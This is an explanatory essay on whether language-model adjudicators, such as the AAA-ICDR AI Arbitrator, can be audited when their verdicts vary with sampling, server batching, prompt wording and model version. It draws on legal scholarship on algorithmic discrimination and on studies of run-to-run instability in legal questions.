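# Auditing language-model adjudicators whose answers vary with the run, the wording and the version

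## Language models as adjudicators and the claim that algorithms are easier to audit than judges

An adjudicator is a person or system that decides legal disputes, such as a judge, an arbitrator or a benefits official. Some institutions have begun giving part of that work to language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can turn the pleadings and evidence in a case into a decision with reasons, in minutes and for very little money.

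Whether anyone should rely on such decisions depends partly on whether outsiders can check them. In an audit, someone other than the decision-maker checks how an adjudicator reaches decisions, either by testing the system or by examining its records. A well-known argument for using algorithms in legal decisions is that they are easier to audit than judges. An auditor can give an algorithm the same case again with only the defendant's race changed, but a judge would remember the first version. Economists and legal scholars developed this argument in the late 2010s with formulas in mind that turn a defendant's or a job applicant's record into a score. Language models differ from those formulas in ways that affect the argument. They can answer an identical question differently on different occasions, small changes in phrasing can change their answers, and the companies that run them can alter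 or withdraw them.

### What a language model receives and returns

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numerical parameters. Its developer sets those parameters by training the model on text. The model's input, called the prompt, is also text. For a small sales dispute, the prompt might contain an instruction to decide whether the buyer may reject the goods and to give reasons, along with the relevant statute, a summary of the facts and each side's arguments.

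Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the whole sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the computation with the longer sequence until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves a random draw, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different answers.

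The model generates the verdict in the same way as the rest of the text, so a person or a second program has to find "the claim succeeds" in the final paragraph. Those words depend partly on the reasons the model has already written. The model also has no separate fields for the facts. The date of delivery, the statute, the tone of the buyer's complaint and the order of the exhibits all arrive in one string of tokens, and any of them can change the probabilities.

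A court or tribunal would usually use a model over the internet through a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs the model and keeps its parameters on its own machines. The tribunal's software sends the provider a prompt and a model identifier, and receives text in return. Some identifiers refer to a snapshot, which is a dated version with its own name. Others refer to whichever version the provider currently prefers, so the same request may reach a different model next month.

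### A working example: the AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court, and to accept the result, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, administers such cases, and the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR) is its international division. In November 2025 the association opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, now also offers the system for two-party, documents-only commercial cases. Both sides must opt in, and if either declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

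A human arbitrator issues every award. The parties submit their positions, evidence and legal authorities, and the AI system summarizes them for the parties to confirm or correct. The system then analyzes the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews and comments on the analysis. Finally, the system drafts a proposed award, which the arbitrator edits and finalizes. The parties do not see the analysis or the draft award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the human arbitrator is responsible for catching any mistakes before the award is issued.

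Some of the system's engineering is public. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. The association's own *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that staff engineer the prompts carefully and use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a fixed collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. The model therefore receives a good deal of text that neither party wrote.

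As of March 2026 the system had not issued its first award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The association advertises resolution times 20 to 25 percent faster, but it gave the same figure before the launch, based on early testing, so the figure is weak evidence of how live cases have gone. The system is useful mainly as a concrete example of what an auditor would face: a model that drafts, a person who signs, and a layer of prompts and retrieved documents in between.

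### Why human discrimination is hard to prove

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the law professor Cass Sunstein make the fullest version of the auditability argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They discuss discrimination in what they call screening decisions, such as choosing whom to hire, admit to college or jail before trial. They begin with the difficulty the law has in dealing with discrimination when a human makes the choice.

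People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or, less obviously, not know them. Kleinberg and colleagues draw on a long line of psychology experiments, including Bibb Latané and John Darley's work on bystanders. Subjects were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The researchers then asked them, in every way they could think of, whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the subjects kept saying that it had not. A manager who says that a candidate "seemed like a good worker" may likewise be sincere but wrong about the cause of the decision. And if managers cannot say why they chose as they did, they can hardly say what they would have done had the applicant been a woman, which is often what a court needs to know.

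Statistics are of limited use in proving discrimination. In one experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that were identical apart from the name, and the résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. That is strong evidence that employers discriminate, but it does not show that any particular employer turned down any particular applicant because of race. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer offered figures showing that the state's courts imposed death more often when the offender was Black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected his challenge because he had not proved discrimination in his own case. Samples can also be too small. If a firm has filled a job ten times in five years and twenty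 qualifications might plausibly have mattered, a statistician has almost nothing to compare.

### What an algorithm lets an examiner do

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can predict what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code: "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." But they argue that an examiner can run it as often as needed, on any input, and can also inspect how its makers built it.

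They distinguish the algorithm that is run, the screener, from the algorithm that builds it, the trainer. The screener takes in one person's characteristics and returns a score, such as the predicted chance that a defendant will miss a court date. The trainer takes in data about past cases and produces the screener. Whoever sets up the trainer has to make choices that a human manager can leave vague: which outcome to predict, which facts about people to make available, and which past cases to learn from. Each choice leaves a record that a court can demand to see. An outside expert with the same data can also repeat the training. If the expert's version predicts much better than the firm's, the firm may have sabotaged its screener to hurt one group.

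Experiments on the finished screener are even simpler. The examiner changes one characteristic of a real applicant and checks whether the decision changes. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "trivial" once the examiner has access, and add that "we need never be surprised by its decisions."

This holds only if the owner stores every component, including the training data, and opens them to examination and experiment. Otherwise, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They expect resistance, especially in the public sector, where agencies often buy their algorithms from firms that treat the inner workings as trade secrets. They do not consider the cost of storage prohibitive, and point out that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress required firms to record every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market. Sunstein (2020) restates the argument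 with the same proviso: algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect "with the right changes to legal and regulatory systems."

The conditions also cover mixed processes in which a person can overrule the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues say that proper regulation would let an examiner see each time this happened. For the AI Arbitrator, that would mean keeping the model's draft with the award that the human arbitrator issued and letting an auditor compare them. The parties cannot compare the two because they receive only the award.

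The half of the argument about construction applies much less well to language models. A bail algorithm has a stated target, such as missed court dates, and critics can ask whether that target was sensible. A general-purpose language model was trained to continue text and then trained further to be helpful. Nobody set it the target of deciding contract disputes correctly, and the leading commercial providers do not share their training data. An auditor of a language-model adjudicator therefore relies almost entirely on the half about experiment, which means running the system, changing something and running it again.

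Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and prominent critic of algorithmic decision-making, argued in the mathbabe blog post *The one great thing about unfair algorithms* (2016) that algorithms are more open to inspection than most human-led processes. She discussed a Texas company that bought up defaulted mortgages, sued 210 homeowners and won about half the time, apparently by counting on luck with judges. If an algorithm had decided all those cases, O'Neil wrote, it would not automatically have been fair, but it would have been a black box that people could experiment with: "We could push through a case and see what happens." If the company had no standing to sue in one case, a court might then dismiss all the similar ones. O'Neil was not recommending algorithms in general. She thought that many of those in use served people in power, and that hardly anybody was yet taking advantage of the chance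 to inspect them.

The American Arbitration Association (2026) now sells a tool that allows something close to O'Neil's experiment. Its Resolution Simulator lets one party to a documents-only construction dispute submit its own materials and get a simulated decision based on the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. The party could presumably submit the case twice, or change a detail and resubmit it. The conclusions it could draw from the result depend on how the system behaves when the same materials are resubmitted unaltered.

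### Replay, counterfactual tests and statistics

"Auditing" covers several activities that require different things from the system. In a replay, the auditor runs a past case again on the same system to see whether it produces the same decision. This checks the record, because a mismatch suggests that someone altered the file, used another version or overruled the output without saying so. In a counterfactual test, the auditor runs the case again with one fact changed, such as a party's name, to see whether that fact affects the result. In a statistical audit, the auditor looks for patterns across many decisions, such as whether one group loses more often than another with comparable claims.

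A simple bail score illustrates all of them. The one below is invented, but courts in parts of the United States use similar scores. A clerk fills in four fields, the points are added up, and a total of 6 or more leads to a recommendation to detain.

| Field | Points | Defendant as recorded | Same defendant, address changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | 2 each, at most 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 | 3 |
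| Earlier conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No fixed address | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 (detain) | 5 (release) |

An auditor can replay the decision in a minute by pulling the form and adding up the points. If the total is 6 and the file records "release", somebody departed from the score's recommendation.

The counterfactual test is in the last column. With a fixed address the defendant scores 5 and is released, so homelessness made the difference in this case. This gives the auditor the finding about one person's decision that *McCleskey* demanded and a human decision-maker could hardly have supplied. The auditor can also work out when homelessness matters for every possible defendant, which no interview with a judge could establish. The three other fields allow only twelve combinations (zero, one, or two or more missed dates; a pending charge or none; a conviction or none). The address can change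 the result only in the two combinations that add up to exactly 5: one missed date with a pending charge and no conviction, or two or more missed dates with a conviction and no pending charge.

For the statistical audit, suppose the court sees 200 defendants in a year who each have one missed date, a pending charge and no conviction. A hundred of them belong to one ethnic group, and 40 of those have no fixed address; of the other hundred, 10 have none. Following the score, the court detains 40 people from the first group and 10 from the second, a rate four times as high. A counterfactual test on ethnicity would find no effect, because the score has no field for ethnicity. Kleinberg and colleagues point out more generally that an algorithm blind to race can still use a stand-in for it. Whether the disparity is unlawful depends on the legal standard. US law separates disparate treatment, which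 is treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is burdening a group through a neutral-looking rule that lacks adequate justification. A counterfactual test provides evidence mostly about disparate treatment, and a statistical audit mostly about disparate impact.

Statistical audits, however, also work on human decisions. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of unjustified disparities for both people and machines. It would flag decisions that favor one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decider intended and whether or not the decider explicitly considered group membership. Algorithms are still easier to audit this way, because an auditor can run as many test cases as the budget allows instead of waiting for real ones. But the special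 advantage that the auditability argument claims for algorithms comes from replay and counterfactual tests, the two kinds of audit that involve running a case again.

### What the argument takes for granted

The audit of the bail score went smoothly because of properties so ordinary in a points table that nobody would think to list them.

The first assumption is that the same input gives the same output. Replay clearly depends on this, since a file marked "release" next to a form that adds up to 6 is suspicious only if 6 always means "detain". The counterfactual test depends on it too. The auditor attributed the difference between detention and release to the address, which is justified only if the original form, run again unchanged, would have led to detention again. Kleinberg and colleagues don't state this assumption, though their remark about never being surprised relies on it. Kim and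 Eisler do state it in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a more recent defense of algorithms in civil rights enforcement. They write that when an algorithm produces a disparity, "outputs are reproducible", and researchers can measure bias under controlled conditions.

The argument also assumes that, apart from the fact under test, only legally relevant differences in the input affect the result. The exception is needed because a counterfactual test checks whether a legally irrelevant fact, such as a name, matters. Whether a police report says that the defendant "sleeps rough" or "is of no fixed abode", the clerk enters the same 1 in the same box, so the difference in wording disappears before the calculation starts. When the auditor changes that entry, nothing else changes with it, and the finding holds for every defendant with the same four entries, however anyone described them. O'Neil's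 hope of dismissing "all similar cases" at once depends on the same assumption, since it would fail if the algorithm treated two similar cases differently because their lawyers wrote differently.

Finally, the auditor has to test the same system that decided the case. Suppose the court revises its table in June and cuts the points for a pending charge from 3 to 2. An auditor who replays a March case on the June table gets a score of 5 and "release", and may accuse a clerk who did nothing wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their framework to cases where the screener, the trainer and the training data are "fixed, stored objects that can be inspected." They exclude systems like web search and online advertising, which retrain so constantly that their owners may have no record of what was running at a given moment. A commenter on O'Neil's post raised the problem of deliberate deception, citing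 Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. A reply said that nobody had really audited that black box, and that an audit is a serious undertaking. But even a serious audit can cover only the behavior that the auditor gets to observe.

### A verdict as a probability

With a language model it is better to speak of the probability of a verdict than of the verdict. Write it as

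P(v | f, w, m, s)

which is the probability that the answer contains verdict v, given the facts f, the wording w in which the prompt presents them, the version m of the model, and the serving conditions s. Serving conditions are everything about how the provider's machines run the model at the time: the setting that governs the random draw, the hardware, the other requests that the machines are handling alongside this one.

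The bail score is a very simple special case of the same notation. P is always 0 or 1, and it depends on f and on the edition of the points table, which anyone can keep a copy of. Wording has no effect because the form has nowhere to enter it, and serving conditions have no effect because 2 + 3 + 1 is 6 on any machine.

Serving conditions can make the same input give different outputs. Suppose a model orders detention with probability 0.7 when the facts, wording and version are fixed. Two independent runs then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the original decision was detention, a replay will return "release" 30 percent of the time, even without tampering or an override. This also makes a single counterfactual test unreliable. If an auditor swaps the defendant's name and runs the case once more, the verdict will differ from the original in 42 percent of such pairs even if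 the name has no influence. At a detention probability of 0.95, the figure falls to 9.5 percent, and at 0 or 1 it is zero, so the problem depends heavily on how close the probability is to 0 or 1 in a given case. An auditor can run the case a hundred times to estimate how often the system would order detention, but cannot determine whether it would do so on a particular run, as they could with a score sheet.

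**Wording** threatens the assumption that only legally relevant differences matter. That assumption requires P to stay the same whenever w changes to another text stating the same facts and arguments. A language model's design doesn't guarantee this, because every token feeds into the computation. Sensitivity to wording also makes counterfactual tests harder to interpret, because an auditor cannot change a fact in a prompt without changing some words. Changing a claimant from male to female, for example, means changing the name and perhaps forty pronouns. If the verdict changes, the cause may be the claimant's sex, or the model's verdict in this case may change with almost any edit to the text. Lawyers will object, with some justification, that wording is not always noise, because choosing words well is a large part of advocacy. That question could not arise with the bail form.

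**The version** of a system that an auditor tests may not be the one that decided the case. Kleinberg and colleagues would solve this problem by requiring the owner to store everything. A tribunal that rents a model can store its prompts and the answers it got, but the provider holds the parameters and decides how long a snapshot stays available. Products built on top of models change as well. The American Arbitration Association has published notes for release 1.6 of the AI Arbitrator, so an auditor who wanted to replay a draft award from an earlier release would have to recover that release, with its prompts, document collection and underlying model. The association monitors the system itself, and a video about the AI Arbitrator's guardrails describes evaluations for reliability and potential bias. Those evaluations could catch a bad release early, but a party contesting an award that an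 earlier release drafted would still need to be able to run that release.

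## Why the same prompt can produce different outputs

Language models answer an identical prompt differently for two reasons. The software that runs them usually draws each token at random, and the machines round their arithmetic in a way that depends on how busy they are. Customers could once switch off the random draw with a setting, but several leading providers have removed that setting from their newest models. The rounding is harder to address, and only the model's operator can do so.

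### From scores to a verdict

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

Suppose the model is deciding the earlier small sales dispute, in which the buyer wants to reject the goods, and has written "This case turns on the". The next word will realistically be either "delivery", which has a score of 2.0, or "notice", which has 1.8. At temperature 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.8) is 6.05, so "delivery" has a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 6.05), or 0.55. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4.0 and 3.6, which raises the probability of "delivery" to 54.6 / (54.6 + 36.6), or 0.60. At temperature 0 the formula would divide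 by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. It selects "delivery" every time, even though the model's scores for the two words are still only 0.2 apart.

Providers often list two related settings next to temperature. Top-k limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

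The chosen word influences everything the model writes after it. An answer that continues with "delivery" will probably discuss how late the goods were and what remedy the statute gives, while one that continues with "notice" will probably discuss whether the buyer complained in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the buyer wins in 60 percent of the answers that continue with "delivery" and 10 percent of those that continue with "notice". At temperature 1 the buyer's overall chance is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375. The buyer is six times as likely to win after "delivery" as after "notice", although neither word states the outcome. The verdict probability P(v | f, w, m, s) is a sum of this kind, taken over every text the model could write before giving verdict v.

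The full text of an answer repeats far less often than its verdict. If an answer involves twenty choices as close as this one, the most likely text has a probability of about 0.55²⁰, or one in 156,000. But thousands of the possible texts may reach the same verdict, that the buyer loses. An auditor who replays a randomly sampled decision therefore shouldn't expect the same reasons word for word, and will learn more by comparing verdicts.

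### What a random seed fixes

A computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. For example, the software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "delivery" if it is below 0.55. If the seed produces 0.30, the result is "delivery", and a replay with the same seed produces 0.30 and "delivery" again.

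The seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. If the probability of "delivery" falls from 0.5500 to 0.5499 on the second run, a draw of 0.54995 gives "notice" instead of "delivery". Only one draw in ten thousand falls in that gap, but a long answer can take thousands of draws, and one different token can change the rest of the text.

The routine that draws each token can also make outputs vary. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, replaced a routine whose results depended on the other requests on the server. Their version uses the seed to compute a random amount for each token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If "delivery" scores 2.0 and "notice" 1.8, and the random amounts are 0.1 and 0.5, the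 totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so "notice" is chosen. The amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token's chance of being chosen equal to its softmax probability. The same scores and seed always produce the same token, even at temperatures above zero.

### Why temperature zero is not repeatable on a shared server

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and draws nothing at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of this. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102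 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 in "New York City". The 992 answers diverged further after that.

The underlying cause is rounding. A language model computes every score through a very large number of additions, and the computer rounds after each one because it stores numbers with a limited number of significant digits. A total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should add up to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

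That explains why order matters, but not why the order would change between two identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel hardware is mostly not the cause, although many engineers have blamed it. Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once, and a total that depended on which core finished first would vary unpredictably. But the calculations by which a model generates text don't normally depend on that, and the same large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time.

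The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it processes together in a batch, which it does to use the hardware efficiently. Suppose each request needs a sum of 1,000 products. With a large batch, every core can take one request and add its products from first to last. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into, say, four stretches of 250, gives them to different cores and then adds the subtotals. This is faster, but it changes the rounding. Batch size follows traffic, so the answer one customer gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

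Such a server is technically deterministic, because the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But each customer controls only one of those requests. To reproduce the conditions behind a draft award from last March, an auditor would have to recreate the traffic on the provider's machines while the model was generating it.

The rounding differences are tiny and change the choice of token only when two scores are almost equal. They may matter for scores of 2.000 and 1.999, but normally not for 2.0 and 1.8. Near-ties are more likely to occur somewhere in a long text, and reasoning models produce very long texts because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is especially pronounced in these models because minor rounding differences in early tokens can grow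 into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. Changing the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter the output in the same way as changing the batch size.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab made inference (running a trained model to get output) deterministic by rewriting the calculations so that the additions for each request happen in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, the software always splits a sum over 1,000 items into three stretches of 256 and one of 232, even when there are enough idle cores to split it further. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

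Deterministic mode is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for the current load. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from a smaller model on one GPU. They took 26 seconds with the standard settings of vLLM, another open-source program for serving models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, or 62 percent longer than the standard settings. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to 34 percent with its two faster configurations, but its tests used fewer requests and much longer answers, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. In LMSYS's sets of 50 trials, the ordinary mode gave as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one.

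LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode is slower, which gives a provider with millions of users a reason to leave it off, but the delay matters less to a tribunal. If a model normally drafts a decision in two minutes, taking a third longer adds 40 seconds to a case that may have taken months to prepare.

Both programs now offer deterministic inference as an option, and both can combine it with a seed at temperatures above zero. vLLM's feature is still in beta, according to its documentation, *Batch Invariance*. The developers have validated it on many open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, several Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and it runs on certain chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. In 2025 SGLang supported the option only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It now also gives instructions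 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

A court should still test the option before relying on it. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's code on several small models and found that none gave batch-independent results, though they did not test the model for which the developers had claimed success. The code has changed considerably since then. Checking is simple. SGLang comes with tests that run prompts in varying batches and count the distinct outputs, and the count should be one.

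Even a successful test applies only to the installation tested. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may produce a different result, which will then repeat just as consistently. A court that wants to replay decisions years later would have to keep the hardware and serving software as well as the model's parameters.

### Commercial models without a temperature setting

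A court can switch on deterministic inference for an open-weight model it runs itself. With a commercial model, only the provider can do so. Customers can change only the settings the provider offers, which on many of the newest models no longer include temperature.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. Claude Opus 4.7 had already begun to reject non-default values in April 2026. A developer asked then, in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, what to do about applications that had relied on temperature zero for "deterministic-ish output".

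OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. Customers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the instruction then no longer applies. This is of limited use to an auditor, because if the tribunal's model reasoned before it drafted the decision, turning reasoning off to control the temperature means testing a different system.

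Google's approach varies by model. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes a sample request to Gemini 3.5 Flash with a temperature of zero and a seed. But Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex reasoning tasks. The software developer Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept the settings in a request but ignore them. This is worse for an audit than an error message, because an auditor could set the temperature to zero, receive an answer as usual, and report in good faith on a condition that never applied.

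OpenAI also tells developers that when reasoning is on, they should remove the option that returns token probabilities. With that option, an auditor could see from a single run that, for example, "rejected" had a probability of 0.55 and "granted" 0.45 when the model stated its verdict. Those probabilities would depend on the reasoning in that run, so they would not be the overall probabilities of each verdict, but they would show a near-tie at the last step. Without them, the auditor has to run the case repeatedly and count the verdicts. A hundred runs estimate a probability near one half to within about 10 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes four hundred runs.

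Running the same case many times is affordable. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. If a case file is 30,000 tokens long and the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and decision each time, a hundred runs cost about $44.

An outside auditor of a commercial model controls the text of the prompt, the model identifier, the number of repetitions and usually an effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons. The default effort differs between models. It is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Claude Fable 5.2, so a tribunal that never specified a level may have changed it by changing models. The provider controls the hardware, batching, safety filters and default settings. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) lists the last two among the things a provider can alter without changing a model's name.

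The loss of the temperature setting helps the auditor in one way, because the tribunal could not have changed the setting either, so the auditor's repeated runs use the same sampling rule that produced the original decision.

### What repeatability leaves unsettled

With deterministic inference, a language model meets the requirement that the same input give the same output, as the points table for bail did automatically. If a replay on the preserved system gives a different decision, the file, the settings or the installation must have changed. But a model can repeat a verdict exactly even when it was close to reaching the opposite one.

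Evidence from outside the law suggests that instability is concentrated in close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) studied language models that compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. Each model judged every comparison ten times at temperature zero, with its version unchanged. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flip rate, meaning the share of verdicts that changed between runs, was 4.9 percent on one set of prompts. Among the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40 percent, so roughly one comparison in eight accounted for all the flips. Rates ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5 and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but treats batching and rounding as likely explanations. If they are the explanation, deterministic inference would reduce all these rates to zero without making the close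 comparisons any less close.

The sales dispute shows that a stable verdict can be misleading. If we treat everything after the first word as a single choice for simplicity, the software picks "delivery" at temperature zero. The buyer is then more likely to win than to lose, so the buyer wins, and with deterministic inference this happens on every replay. Yet at temperature 1 the same model finds for the seller in 62.5 percent of runs on the same file. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but the result may not be the most probable verdict.

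Fixing the seed at temperature 1 has a similar drawback, because it hides how divided the model is and the choice of seed can decide the case. SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 unless the customer chooses another. In the sales dispute, seed 42 might produce a win for the buyer on every replay, while seed 43 produces one for the seller. A court could show how divided the model was by running seeds 1 to 100 and publishing the results. Any auditor with the same installation would get the same hundred verdicts, perhaps 38 for the buyer and 62 for the seller.

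## How often verdicts change when a legal question is repeated

To measure run-to-run variation, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put each of 500 legal questions 20 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, with identical wording and the temperature at zero. Each question describes a dispute between two parties and asks which should win. All three models sometimes found for different parties on different runs of the same question. The results are for models that were leading when the experiment first appeared in 2025, but their makers have since replaced them.

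### Questions that divided the judges

The 500 questions come from US appeals in which at least one judge dissented. Suttle and Lillis (2026) take some of the test cases in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* from this dataset. They explain that appellate judges are competent and want to get the answer right, so a dissent means the question was hard enough for experts to disagree. OpenAI's o1 model turned each case into a question by reading all the judges' opinions and writing a summary with three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

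One of the questions is based on *Lanphere & Urbaniak v. Colorado* (1994). Colorado had stopped releasing names and addresses from certain criminal justice records to anyone who meant to use them to solicit business. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery program wanted to write to people charged with traffic and alcohol offenses, and argued that the restriction violated their constitutional rights. GPT-4o gave its more common verdict in 12 of 20 runs and Claude 3.5 in 11. Gemini 1.5 split ten to ten, which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. The researchers chose this example because all three models were so unstable on it, and it isn't typical of the 500 questions.

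The study counts a question as stable only if all 20 answers name the same party, so a 19-to-1 split is unstable, just like a 10-to-10 split. If a model gives the less common verdict with probability q, that verdict appears at least once in 20 runs with probability 1 − (1 − q)²⁰. This is 18 percent when q is 0.01 and 64 percent when q is 0.05, but two runs would disagree only 2 percent and 9.5 percent of the time, respectively. The share of questions labeled unstable can therefore be many times larger than the share of decisions that a single replay would contradict.

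The choice of hard questions also limits how far the results apply to a tribunal's ordinary work. A claim for an unpaid invoice with a signed contract and no defense would probably get the same answer in all 20 runs. Hard questions also make accuracy difficult to interpret. A researcher can count how often a model agrees with the majority of the court, but a qualified judge who heard the same case thought the majority was wrong. Suttle and Lillis therefore treat such questions as having no uncontroversial right answer. A model that splits ten to ten will agree with the majority in half of its runs, whichever side had the better argument.

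GPT-4o's verdicts looked much steadier in an experiment where precedent settled the point. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions of the file contained a precedent that required the court to uphold the conviction, and others contained one that pointed to reversal. GPT-4o applied the precedent correctly, and tests with many other models largely confirmed the result. This fits the idea that a model's verdicts vary less when the law supplies a clear answer, but it is only indirect evidence, because the experiment tested which factors influence the verdict, not how often identical runs disagree.

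### Longer tasks and changing reasons

A later study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on more kinds of legal work. Its author summarizes it in the National Law Review article *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025). Each model did each task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make its answers as consistent as possible. Answers that used different words counted as consistent if they meant the same thing.

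| Task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying legal principles to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing relevant authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

Deciding a case mostly resembles the second row, although a written decision also needs the authorities in the third. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model overall on complex tasks, reached 57 percent. The study required both the outcome and the reasoning to match, so this does not mean that the model changed its verdict 43 percent of the time.

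The complex tasks also had more and longer parts, which lowers the figure almost automatically. If a task has five parts and the model is consistent on each independently with probability 0.9, all five will match with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The same applies to a tribunal's decision that covers jurisdiction, liability, several heads of damages and costs. The winner may be the same in every run while the amount awarded changes.

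Changes in the reasons matter even if the verdict stays the same, and an auditor who compares only the verdicts will miss them. Suppose one draft rejects a buyer's claim because the goods met the contract, and another because the buyer complained too late. The buyer would challenge the first with an expert's report on the goods and the second with a copy of an email showing when they complained.

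Comparing reasons across hundreds of drafts requires a structure. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) developed one for Italian tax judgments in *From Judgments to Issues*. They use the language model DeepSeek V3 to divide each judgment into separate legal issues and list the outcome, the facts relied on, the legal references and the judge's reasoning for each. In one judgment, the issue was whether a new farm business could deduct the VAT on a tractor before it had produced anything. The court held that it could, because the purchase was related to the business. An auditor could process two drafts of the same decision this way to see whether they relied on the same facts and law.

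A weakness of this comparison is that another language model performs it. The model is prompted for the "main legal issues (typically one or two)" and must judge which those are, so two extractions from the same judgment could yield different issues. Piccioli and colleagues had two tax law experts annotate 50 judgments to compare the model with the experts and the experts with each other. An auditor would also need to extract the issues from a single draft several times. Otherwise, variation in the extraction could be mistaken for variation in the adjudicator's reasons.

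### Newer models, with and without a rulebook

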